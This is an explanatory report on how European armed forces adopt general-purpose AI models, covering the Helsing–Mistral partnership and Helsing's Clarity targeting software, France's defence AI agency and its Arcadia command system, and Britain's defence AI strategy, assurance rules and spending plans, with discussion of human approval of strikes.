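# European armed forces and advanced AI models: Helsing, Mistral, France and Britain

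## What did Helsing and Mistral agree to build, and what has come of it?

European armed forces are adopting general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task because their developers trained them on very large collections of text and images. Office staff can use one to summarise or translate documents, intelligence analysts can use one to sort reports and photographs, and a headquarters can use one to draft orders or compare plans. In a drone or a weapon, a model can pick out objects or help to steer. Mistakes become more serious across these uses, from a bad summary that wastes an afternoon to a wrong identification that can kill someone.

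Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Most come from American companies, and Europeans disagree about whether their armed forces should depend on them. Two European companies are prominent in that debate. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, began with military software and now also builds drones. Mistral AI, a French company, develops large language models, which take in and produce text. Some of them are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. In early 2025 many people considered Mistral Europe's closest competitor to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Europe boosts military AI as Mistral and Helsing form defence tech alliance* (2025), though observers dispute whether its models are frontier models. The French armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral.

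European alternatives have to match the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and reports on a shared map, uses AI to mark possible military objects, and helps staff decide what to do about them. NATO bought it in 2025, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa.

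Sellers on both sides of the Atlantic call their systems "sovereign", which ought to mean that the state using a system controls it. But a system has five layers, and a state can control some without controlling the others: the chips, the computing site that houses them, the model, the application through which soldiers use the model, and the data. The word is therefore only useful when it refers to a specific layer. A ministry can own the computing site and the data but run an American model there. Even if it runs a French model, it can still depend on Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

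### The announcement in Paris

Helsing and Mistral announced a "strategic partnership" on 10 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. In its press release, Helsing (2025) said it would contribute its experience with military AI, citing its strike drones in Ukraine and its electronic-warfare work for the Eurofighter jet. Mistral would contribute its generative models. The joint work would focus on vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions in words and output actions for a machine to carry out. The companies said these models would let military machines make sense of their surroundings and communicate naturally with operators, and would allow faster and more reliable decisions.

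The timing made sense for Helsing because it now had machines of its own for such a model to steer. Sraders (2025), in *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop LLMs for defence*, noted that the company had only just moved from battlefield software into producing autonomous attack drones. Both companies also had money to spend, as Helsing had raised €450 million in 2024 at a valuation of €4.95 billion, and Mistral €600 million at €5.8 billion.

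The release is about a page long and omits most of the terms a contract would include. It gives no sum of money or timetable and names no product or customer. It also leaves open who would own a jointly trained model, whether Mistral would build a new model or adapt an existing one, and whose computers would be used for training. Press coverage was unclear even about what the partners would develop. Sraders's headline refers to large language models, which produce text for a person to read, rather than vision-language-action models, which produce movement.

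### From a spoken order to a movement

The technique comes from robotics. In a typical design, speech-recognition software turns the operator's order into text. Another step splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. An image encoder cuts the camera picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. The words and image squares are now both represented as lists of numbers, so one large neural network can process them in a single sequence. The network links the words "the road" to the squares that show a road.

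The network uses that sequence to compute an action, which is also a set of numbers for how fast to turn, how fast to climb and where to point the camera. One common method divides each range into steps and treats each step as a word in the model's vocabulary, so the model produces a turn the way a chatbot produces a word. If a drone can turn at up to 30 degrees per second in either direction, dividing that range into 256 steps makes each step a little under a quarter of a degree per second. Other designs output a short, smooth stretch of movement instead. Ordinary flight-control software then carries out the command, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

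Developers usually start with a model that already connects images with text. They then train it on recordings of people carrying out instructions, which include the camera images, the words of the instruction and the control signals. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise *p*(action | images, instruction), the probability it gives to what the demonstrator did next. The model therefore learns by imitation, which works best when the scene resembles the recordings. The formula doesn't measure whether an action was sensible or lawful. Such a model appeals to armies because an operator can use ordinary speech to give orders nobody programmed in advance, perhaps to several machines at once.

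For example, the operator of an unarmed reconnaissance drone might say, "Search the road north of the bridge and report any vehicles." This example is hypothetical and does not describe a Helsing product.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Engine noise garbles "north", or the area has two bridges | The operator checks the search area on a map before the drone sets off |
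| Flight | A gust pushes the drone off its line, the camera now shows a scene unlike the training recordings, and the next command is worse | The operator calls the drone back; separate software enforces a boundary that staff set beforehand |
| Recognition | A farm lorry under a net resembles an army truck | An analyst looks at the picture and not only at the label |
| Report | The model writes "three military trucks" with no hint that one was a guess | Whoever receives the report asks for the image and position behind each item |

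Small error rates add up across such a chain. If each of the four stages came out right 95 times in 100, and the errors were independent, the whole mission would come out right about 81 times in 100. A person can catch some of the errors, but mostly over a radio link. When an enemy jams the link, only the limits that staff set before take-off remain. Yet jamming is one of the main reasons an army would want a drone that can act without its operator.

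### What the partners have shown since

Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), a customer page dated 24 April 2026, is a single paragraph that restates the announcement made fourteen months earlier in nearly the same phrases. It mentions no joint model, trial or user. Secret military work would leave the same thin public record, so the record is weak evidence that the partnership has failed and no evidence that it has produced something.

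Helsing has meanwhile grown quickly, raising $1.8 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $18 billion, up from a reported €12 billion a year earlier. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe’s biggest defense-startup round*, reported that the company said it was still predominantly European-owned. Ownership of the supplier is separate from the five layers, since a European-owned company can still sell software that runs on American chips. Ruitenberg writes that Helsing's offerings include the HX-2 strike drone, a battlefield software package called Altra and a proposed autonomous fighter jet, the CA-1. He names the arms makers Rheinmetall, Kongsberg and Saab as partners but not Mistral, though his list is only a sample.

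France and Germany had planned a joint fighter jet as the centrepiece of the Future Combat Air System, but the plan collapsed in June 2026 after a long feud between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault over who would lead. Germany kept one part, the "combat cloud", which is software that lets crewed aircraft, drones, sensors and weapons share data and act together. *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing documents seen by Politico, that Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing to write this software. Despite the headline, Germany was still only "lining up" the deal.

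The Bundestag's budget committee then approved a smaller amount in July, agreeing to a research and technology project worth more than €220 million, according to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026). The project includes the software core, called MissionOSBw, two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft and two ground control stations. The smaller amount therefore covers more than the software, and neither Stan nor CPM Defence Network explains the difference. Helsing is developing the core with other German companies.

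By early November 2026 the German procurement office had a first release of the MissionOSBw source code, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). Germany owns the code and may adapt it for future weapon systems without going back to Helsing. That gives it real control at the application layer, more than most buyers of military software get. MissionOSBw is a framework for connecting other software, not a general-purpose model. Its design is modular, so a company can add a radar or an autonomy function without rebuilding the whole system. But the text that CPM Defence Network printed, which comes from the Bundeswehr's own equipment press office, puts the trials with the experimental aircraft in the future, and as of November 2026 nobody has shown in flight that the software works.

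### Clarity

Clarity, which Helsing launched in Berlin on 11 November 2026, is the product closest to the subject of the Paris announcement. It takes in sensor feeds, satellite and drone data, public sources, written reports and data from the systems a unit already runs, and it outputs possible targets. Helsing presents it as software for military intelligence. *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026), published by the German trade outlet hartpunkt, calls it targeting software, for detecting and assigning targets. That description is plainer, and it fits the aim that Helsing's co-chief executive, Gundbert Scherf, stated at the launch, to "connect what is seen to what is struck".

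Hundreds of AI agents do the work in parallel. An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps and can use other software. According to *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents share a single evidence base and an ontology, which is a common map of how the data fit together. An ontology lets the software treat a vehicle in a patrol's written report and a shape in a satellite image as possibly the same thing. *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that each assessment also links to the evidence behind it, so that an operator can open the picture or report.

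Under Helsing's conditions, Clarity may nominate a target only when independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms. The operator then reviews the evidence, chooses whether to engage each object, and must authorise every transfer of target information to a weapon. The system stores each decision with the name of the person who made it.

Two of those conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Sources that look independent may not be, because two reports can come from the same drone video, and two agents that run on the same model will tend to make the same mistake. "High" confidence means little without a number, and a confidence score is useful only if someone has checked how often the system is right when it reports that score. EconoTimes gives no threshold, error rate or test result in its account of the launch.

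Helsing's offer is fairly specific about sovereignty. The customer owns the computers on which Clarity runs. Helsing develops the models and the connections to other systems in Europe, and the customer keeps authority over the data, the deployed models and the operation of the system. That covers four of the five layers, but the offer does not mention chips. The contrast with Palantir's Maven is deliberate. Robert Fink, Helsing's technology chief, helped to build Palantir. Palantir told dpa that it cannot read customers' data without instruction or lock customers out of copies they run locally.

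Helsing named no military customer for Clarity and gave no date for its entry into service. The Munich Eye's *Helsing unveils AI platform for military real-time analysis* says the Bundeswehr is already testing Clarity, but it cites only unspecified "reports", which is too little to rely on. Germany's forces aim to start introducing AI-enabled systems in 2027, but Reuters, whose report EconoTimes relays, did not identify Clarity as one of them. Clarity's competitors are much further along. Maven is already in routine use at the Pentagon and NATO. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2025 that its own combat system, DELTA, was in use at every level of its forces and supported the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day.

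No source links Mistral's models to Clarity, MissionOSBw or any other Helsing product. Helsing says it trained Clarity's models on real operational data, synthetic data and simulations, which suggests in-house work, though it could have started with another company's open-weight model and trained it further. Clarity also differs from the vision-language-action models the partners promised in Paris. Helsing describes Clarity as producing target information for people and weapons to use, whereas a vision-language-action model would steer the machine.

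### Who approves a strike

Helsing says publicly that humans stay in command, and for Clarity it has put this into practice through the approval steps above. Those steps cover the route from sensor data to a weapon, but not what a strike drone may do by itself after launch, for instance when it has lost its radio link and the target has moved. Helsing also limits which customers it supplies. The World Economic Forum's *Helsing*, a short company profile, describes it as a supplier to "democratic governments".

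Mistral has committed itself to less in connection with this partnership. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said in the 2025 release that Mistral's models were "instrumental in developing a new generation of defence systems". Neither that release nor the 2026 customer page contains a rule on autonomous weapons or a requirement that a person approve an attack. Terms of use could impose one, but their effect would be limited. A supplier that runs its model as an online service can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Once an army has a copy on its own closed network, the state controls the model and the supplier has little beyond its contract to prevent misuse.

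The main criticism of approval steps like Clarity's is that they can become a formality. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, welcomes the record of names because it would let investigators establish who had decided after an error. But he points out that Helsing leaves open how much responsibility the operator bears, and that each additional AI proposal adds to the load on the person confirming. In a hypothetical case of 120 proposals an hour, an operator would have 30 seconds for each. After the first hundred turned out to be correct, it would take unusual discipline to open the evidence for the next one, and the name in the log would mostly determine who takes the blame.

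Helsing's answer lies in the design. The system is supposed to filter out weak cases before an operator sees them, the operator can open the evidence with a click, and Fink stresses access controls and traceability. These sensible measures would help an operator who has time to use them, but they do not deal with speed, which is a large part of what Helsing is selling. Scherf's opening argument for Clarity was that armies need intelligence that "keeps pace with the fight". Linnemann expects that only operational use will show whether Clarity can speed up the work without diluting responsibility. An army could get part of the answer sooner and more cheaply by planting false targets in an exercise, running the system at wartime pace, and counting how many of those targets its operators approve.

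## How does France use Mistral's models in its armed forces?

Mistral's work with the French state has produced more than its work with Helsing, though much of the French work still consists of agreements and trials. The company's customer is the armed forces ministry, the Ministère des Armées, and it deals mainly with AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency.

### AMIAD

The Ministère des Armées created AMIAD on 1 May 2024 and attached it directly to the minister, according to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans. The forces already had more than 400 AI projects, ranging from bare ideas to tools that units were using, according to the ministry's press file *L'IA enjeux de défense*. AMIAD's job is to turn more of the ideas into tools.

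Bertrand Rondepierre, who left Google DeepMind to run AMIAD, described the agency's work to deputies in January 2025. According to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), AMIAD sorts AI by where people use it. Office tools serve the ministry as they would any large company. Headquarters tools help staff make sense of intelligence or logistics during an operation, when they still have some time to think. Embedded AI runs inside missiles, aircraft and other equipment that must react at once. The agency builds some products itself, orders others from companies and develops the rest jointly, because classified data can't circulate freely.

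It had 105 staff on 1 January 2025 and wanted about 300 by the end of 2026, a tenth of them military. Its main site is at Bruz in Brittany, where it shares facilities with the DGA, the state's arms procurement agency. A research site at Palaiseau, on the campus of the École polytechnique near Paris, does more basic work and publishes papers.

French politicians usually put defence AI funding up to 2030 at about €2 billion, but AMIAD controls only part of it. Rondepierre, who put the total at €1.8 billion, told the Assemblée nationale that the ministry had chosen to leave many programmes with the DGA, including the planned combat drone. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* gives an AI budget of €130 million for 2024, due to double by the end of the 2024–2030 spending plan. If the budget rises steadily, it will total roughly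 €1.4 billion over the seven years, so the larger figures presumably include other spending.

The army, navy and air force are AMIAD's customers. They keep their own data and may build their own tools, while AMIAD handles what they all need, such as computing and security approval, and takes on problems that are too hard for one service. In December 2025, the DGA awarded Airbus a contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to systems that Airbus had supplied to the forces. Airbus (2025) said that it and the DGA were working with AMIAD. The first job is to merge satellite data automatically with data from Spationav, the French maritime surveillance system.

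### French site, American chips

In October 2024 the ministry ordered a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms operator Orange. It is at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. The Ministère des Armées (2024) said it would have no internet connection and that French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. Both the armed forces and defence companies can use it. The ministry also called it the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe, which is hard to check because governments don't usually publish details of classified machines.

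*France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS, dates the start of Asgard's operations to September 2025 and notes that its processors come from Nvidia. France therefore controls the computing site and the data, but not the supply of chips. Keeping the machine off the internet makes it much harder for an outsider to steal its data or for a supplier to switch it off from abroad. Rondepierre warned deputies that the hardware would be obsolete within a few years, and said that France had to buy from Nvidia because of its near-monopoly. If Washington stopped sales, Asgard would probably keep running, but France would have trouble getting spare parts or a replacement.

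### GenIAl, the office assistant

The ministry's own assistant, GenIAl, is in everyday use. After a trial of several months, the ministry opened it to all civilian and military staff on its internal network at the start of 2025. At first, it could answer questions, help with drafting, summarise and translate documents, transcribe speech, and extract text from images (Ministère des Armées, 2025). A team in the ministry's administrative secretariat developed it with the defence staff and the DGA, and AMIAD was one of several bodies that helped deploy it.

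GenIAl had reached more than 100,000 users by April 2026, according to RSIS. That is wide adoption for a military office tool, but the count may include people who tried it once. RSIS gives no figures for how often staff use it, how much time they save or how many errors they find.

It is also unclear how much of this use involves Mistral's models. When the ministry launched GenIAl, it said it had adapted the chatbot's model to military vocabulary but did not name the model. RSIS describes GenIAl just after noting the ministry's preference for Mistral over OpenAI and Anthropic, so a reader could easily take GenIAl for a Mistral product.

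### From a partnership to a framework agreement

On 4 March 2025 Rondepierre and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, signed a memorandum at Palaiseau. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), it provided for turning some products into tools for the French forces and for joint research on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation and models small enough to run inside equipment. The research topics largely overlap with those in Mistral's announcement with Helsing three weeks earlier.

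Rondepierre had already told the Assemblée nationale that he wanted Mistral because it had French roots and an international reputation. In return, the company would get a demanding customer it could show to others, and unusual problems to work on, such as hyperspectral imagery, which records many more bands of light than an ordinary camera. He did not want to turn Mistral into an arms company because that would distract it from its main business. He also wanted AMIAD's own engineers to be able to carry on alone if developers stopped releasing their models openly.

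France went further on 16 December 2025, when the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement. The ministry announced it on 8 January 2026 without giving its value. Marchandon reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and affiliated public bodies may use Mistral's models, software and services. The affiliated bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. AMIAD oversees the agreement. Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models on defence data.

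Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A model fine-tuned on thousands of French military orders learns their abbreviations and layout, and this takes far less computing power than training a new model. Rondepierre said in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defence would have tied up the ministry's entire computer. But a model can memorise parts of its examples and repeat them to any user. If Mistral fine-tunes a copy on secret intelligence, the ministry has to treat that copy as secret too, and may need separate copies for different levels of clearance. Neither Marchandon nor Army Recognition reports who would own such a model.

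A framework agreement lets public bodies order on fixed terms, but it doesn't show that any of them has ordered anything. Army Recognition writes in its headline that France "deploys" Mistral and describes soldiers translating manuals and searching scanned field reports, but it labels those uses as its own inference. Mistral AI's customer page, *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), repeats the themes of the 2025 memorandum and names no product.

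Political backing has grown since then. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). EU treaties use nearly the same phrase for cases where a government may set aside common market rules, so the declaration could make it easier for France to favour a French supplier.

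### Contracts, ships and robots

Thierry (2026) described more specific uses in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, an interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's deputy director for technology, published on 31 October 2026. Thierry presents the partnership's purpose as using Mistral's models to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run Pendragon, a robotic unit, but does not show that buyers or crews rely on them every day. GenIAl is still the only general-purpose assistant that the ministry has clearly said is in service.

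A mistake would do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A procurement officer can read a draft contract before anyone signs it, and a naval planner can use ordinary software to check a proposed route against fuel, tides and the ship's speed. There may be no time to check anything when a model is used with a group of armed robots.

Pendragon is also the furthest from use. In March 2025 the ministry gave AMIAD a project to develop autonomous robots that work as a pack, which appears to be the origin of Pendragon. As of April 2026, RSIS described its aim as creating a combat unit of autonomous robots, and called it an example of AI's "tangible impact" on the military. That claim is premature, because France was still trying to create the unit. The supporting research is also at an early stage. AMIAD and the engineering school ENSTA agreed to set up a joint laboratory for robotics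 and drones only in February 2026, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*.

"Running" a robotic unit could mean that a language model turns an officer's order into a task for each robot and leaves the driving to other software. It could also mean that a vision-language-action model, of the kind Mistral and Helsing promised, steers the robots itself. An officer can read and correct a list of tasks before the robots set off, but can't do that with a stream of steering commands.

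### Arcadia

Arcadia, an AI-supported command-and-control system, is the most ambitious French project that involves Mistral. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, called it "our response to Maven", the Palantir system that NATO uses. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, names Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus among the companies developing Arcadia with the armed forces, but doesn't say which parts Mistral supplies.

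It builds on Artemis, an earlier ministry project for processing large amounts of defence data. Artemis had a poor reputation in parliament, where one deputy complained in 2025 that it had yet to show concrete results. Rondepierre, who had conceived it in 2015, accepted the blame and said the technology had probably not been ready.

Arcadia is a combination of programmes. One is a "kill web", a network that lets any suitable weapon respond to what any sensor finds, instead of tying each weapon to a fixed chain of command posts. General Olivier Coquet, head of the army's technical section, said the army would build the web first around Atlas, the Thales system that controls French artillery (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness*). The aim is to shorten the time between seeing a target and firing at it.

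French officers have given less detail about how the network merges data than about the network itself, but any such system has to work roughly like this. Suppose a drone crew films a gun, and a minute later a radar tracks a shell back to nearly the same spot. Each report enters the system with a position, a time and a source. Software compares the reports and, if they match closely enough, draws one gun on the shared map instead of two. Staff decide whether to engage it, and the kill web finds a battery in range. If the matching is too loose, the software records two guns as one and the second survives, while matching that is too strict makes the battery waste shells on a gun that isn't there.

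A shared picture also requires data that people are allowed to share. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that French secrecy rules are still designed for paper documents locked in safes, and that intelligence, tactical and logistics data are kept apart under different classifications. He said combining them was his main task for 2025. A better model won't solve this problem, which may hold Arcadia back more than anything Mistral does.

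Arcadia's main design choice is to spread the system out. Rommen explains in *NATO drills* that it links command posts to servers in the field in a mesh, a network in which data can take many routes. Maven is more centralised. If an enemy destroys a server or jams a link, the remaining posts keep working with the data they hold, which suits a war in which headquarters are targets. But while a link is down, two posts may hold different versions of the battle, one showing a bridge standing and the other showing it destroyed, and a person or software must reconcile them when the link returns. Field servers also have less computing power than a data centre, which limits the size of the models they can run.

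Justel also wants an open architecture, so that any company can connect to it and no supplier owns the data. That would give France control over the application and data layers, but not necessarily over the chips in the field servers.

### Berthier

The army has its own large language model for staff officers, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff. Officers use it to summarise information, find operational data and help draft possible courses of action, while commanders make the decision. The best evidence for Berthier is Justel's briefing to reporters, which Ruitenberg covered for Defense News.

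"Its own" could mean that the army trained Berthier from scratch or that it fine-tuned an existing open-weight model. Fine-tuning seems more likely, given what Rondepierre said about computing power. Justel did not say whether the model uses Mistral's technology. He spoke of Berthier in the present tense, which suggests that staff are using it, but he did not say how many people use it or how its drafts compare with those of officers working without it.

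### The trials and the slipping date

The army has tried Arcadia in Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania, and in Orion 26 in France. Orion ran from October 2025 to the end of April 2026 and simulated a hostile country's invasion of a NATO member. Its main land part tested new ways of running the headquarters of the 1st French Army Corps and the 1st French Division, according to Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise ‘Orion 26’*.

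France then planned to deploy Arcadia at CWIX, NATO's exercise for connecting allied systems, in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. Justel said Arcadia followed NATO's standards for joining national networks and that Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the standards' principles and was working towards certification. CWIX is a good test of whether two systems can exchange data, but success there wouldn't show that commanders decide better or faster.

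None of the officers who described these trials gave a measured result. General Benoît Desmeulles, commander of the 1st Corps, came closest in April 2026, when he told reporters, including Ruitenberg, that his corps was getting "very, very good" results from working around shared data, with "a little way to go". He was praising a way of working more than any product. More useful evidence would be the time from a drone sighting to a fire order, with and without Arcadia, or the share of objects on the map that were really there.

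Desmeulles also said that the French equivalent of Maven could be available within a few months, and for exercises in September 2027. The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026, and Lausson (2026), in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*, reports that it will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027. The September exercises could still use a version that isn't yet in service, but the system is no longer expected within a few months.

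France is making the political case before the software is ready. The chief of the defence staff said in October that France could not leave the mastery of data to China or the United States, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). A week earlier, La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) had reported that Arcadia had for now failed to win EU money because it was too French.

### Who decides to fire

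In an earlier AI strategy, the Ministère des Armées committed the forces to comply strictly with international humanitarian law, whose requirements include distinguishing fighters from civilians. Rondepierre explained to deputies how this law applies to AI. The commander remains responsible for an attack, whatever software is used in it. The state must still examine whether a new weapon is lawful, though it needs different kinds of evidence when the weapon uses AI.

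AMIAD doesn't write these rules. The ministry has a doctrine and an ethics committee, and AMIAD's role is to give commanders the technical means to exercise their responsibility. Rondepierre said it does this by designing tools with the troops who will use them, and by auditing outside products to check that they are secure and behave as intended.

A commander can be responsible for a weapon without watching it fire. Rondepierre described two arrangements to the Assemblée nationale. In the first, the commander approves the shot. In the second, which he raised for battlefields where jamming cuts the radio link, the commander gives the machine a clear order in advance about the conditions under which it may fire. The second arrangement at least addresses the loss of the radio link, which Helsing's approval steps for Clarity leave open.

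The order can go out of date. A commander might, for example, order a machine to attack armoured vehicles in a given valley between four and six in the morning. At five, a crew might climb out with its hands up, or an armoured ambulance might drive in. The commander is still responsible but can no longer intervene. The outcome then depends on whether the machine detects the change, and on how small an area and how short a time the order covered.

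Catherine Hervieu, a deputy, put the main criticism in terms of speed. She cited reports that Israeli operators had looked only very briefly at targets suggested by AI before ordering strikes, and asked what AMIAD had learned from this. Rondepierre declined to comment on the Israeli case but accepted the general point. He said that one purpose of military AI is to shorten the cycle from observation to action, and that humans can't keep up if the cycle shrinks towards zero. He said this depends on how people choose to design and use the tools. That is true, but Coquet said the army wants its kill web "as quickly as possible", and the purpose of a kill web is to fire faster.

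Rondepierre was less convincing when he said that engineers know very exactly what effects their systems will have. That may be true of a conventional fire-control computer, but it isn't true of large neural networks, whose developers regularly find behaviour they had not expected, and testing can cover only some of the situations a robot will meet. Pendragon would be a good system for deputies to ask about, since he also told them that he could show concrete proof that AMIAD had followed its ethical procedure for any particular system they raised.

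## What has Britain planned for AI in its armed forces, and whose systems does it buy?

Britain published a strategy for military AI in June 2022, almost two years before France created AMIAD. It issued detailed rules in 2024, and most of the money followed in 2026. Palantir, the American maker of Maven, is the supplier at the centre of the political argument.

### The 2022 strategy

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) had four aims, according to *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy overview 2022* (2022), a summary by the trade association ADS. The ministry wanted to become "AI ready", adopt AI quickly and on a large scale, strengthen Britain's defence AI industry, and influence how the rest of the world develops the technology. It recognised that commercial companies were leading the field, and planned to encourage the use of existing products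 with little or no adaptation. Since most frontier models come from American companies, this preference made it likely from the start that the ministry would buy from American suppliers.

A companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), set five ethical principles. Staff must consider how a system affects people, make clear which humans are responsible for it, and make sure the people who work with it understand it well enough. They must also reduce the risk of bias and unintended harm, and show that the system is reliable and secure.

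The 2022 policy promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The phrase seems broad enough to cover both arrangements that Rondepierre described in France: a person approves each shot, or sets limits in advance, as a ship might need against missiles that arrive within seconds.

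### Who approves a system, and on what evidence

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the principles into instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. A project team rates the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact. The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, can approve minor or moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment approvals committee. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

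The rating covers the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards can therefore lower the rating, which allows someone of lower rank to approve the system.

The evidence starts with a definition of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Developers keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for verification by an independent team. They must show that the system works throughout the defined conditions, including at their limits, and behaves safely outside them. For a model that spots vehicles from a drone, that might mean testing in fog and snow as well as on a clear day. After retraining a model, they repeat the old tests, because it can lose abilities it had. The ministry puts so much weight on testing because it accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by a neural network.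 If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

Each major part of the ministry also needs a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The UK Defence Journal (2025) reported that every part had appointed an officer by 2025. When the Ministry of Defence issued the rules, it called them an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. Teams that couldn't comply were to understand the risk and plan how they would. The rules were still hard to apply in 2026, when *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examined the practical problems.

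Foreign and commercial products have to meet the same standard. Before Britain uses AI developed abroad, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Teams must also document where all the training data came from, which would be very difficult for a general-purpose model whose developer trained it on much of the internet and treats the details as a trade secret. They must check foreign export controls too, so that Britain stays free to maintain, modify and operate what it buys. This is a matter of sovereignty at the model and data layers, although the ministry doesn't use that term.

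### The 2025 review and the targeting web

The government published its Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025 and accepted all 62 recommendations the same day, as techUK's *Defence Tech and the Strategic Defence Review* (2025) recorded. The review treats AI as part of most future equipment, from the Army's means of finding and striking targets to the drones that will fly from the Navy's carriers. Its central digital project is the digital targeting web, which would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. The review recommended delivering a first usable version, or "minimum viable product", in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

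The announced cost was less clear than the dates. The Ministry of Defence promised "more than £1 billion" in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, but *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025) gives the figure as "up to £1bn".

The review team thought the ministry had underfunded digital work for years. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), one member wrote that the ministry had repeatedly given digital projects lower priority than older equipment programmes, and that purchases worth more than £20 million took 6.5 years on average.

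### One tank, from radar to weapon

POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes the web as a set of connected systems that support human decisions. In one of its hypothetical examples, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. This is the first step where a model could be used, to classify the signal as a probable tank. The software passes the report to a commander and shows that a reconnaissance drone is nearby. The commander decides whether to send the drone.

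The drone finds the vehicle and confirms its position. A second model might label the picture, and an analyst can check the label. The system then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which could be another tank, an armed drone or artillery. A person should then decide whether to attack, which includes judging whether the vehicle is a lawful target and who else is close to it. POST's example stops at the match. In its other example, drones approach an island base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down.

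The ministry has not yet published the web's technical design, so the exact division of work between models and people is partly guesswork. But the example shows how software can shape a decision that formally belongs to a person, because the system has picked out one object and suggested one weapon by the time the commander decides. JSP 936 tells teams to identify other sources of information so that they can judge how far the AI's advice is influencing the operator.

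### What the money is for

Detailed funding came with the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026. It was originally due in autumn 2025, according to techUK (2026). The main items related to AI are:

| Programme | Planned spending, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Backbone | £5.5bn | Shared networks, cloud computing and data services |
| Digital targeting web | £1.8bn | Links between sensors, decision-makers and weapons |
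| Project Asgard | £370m | Faster finding and striking of targets by the Army |
| Taskforce RAID | £100m | Projects of six to nine months on planning, drone swarms, intelligence and electronic warfare |
| Project Frontier and related work | £100m | Decision-support tools at every level of secrecy |
| AI for land command and control | £80m | Applications that help Army commanders decide |
| Underwater AI | £20m | Handling large amounts of undersea surveillance data |

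The specific AI programmes in the last four rows come to £300 million over four years, less than the Army will spend on Asgard alone. The ministry says its AI spending will be much larger because AI is part of many other programmes, which is plausible but makes the total impossible to check. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, describes the £1.8 billion for the web as additional money, but the plan gives it only as a total, so it may include the £1 billion announced in 2025. The plan explains only £420 million of the £5.5 billion for the Digital Backbone, as improvements to the infrastructure behind the web. In July 2026 an MP asked in a written question what the rest was for (UK Parliament, 2026).

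Under the plan, the Defence AI Centre remains the ministry's permanent centre for AI, and the ministry promises to recruit and train more specialists. It is also setting up a group of "digital warfighters" who will deploy alongside conventional troops to analyse battlefield data and use AI systems and drones.

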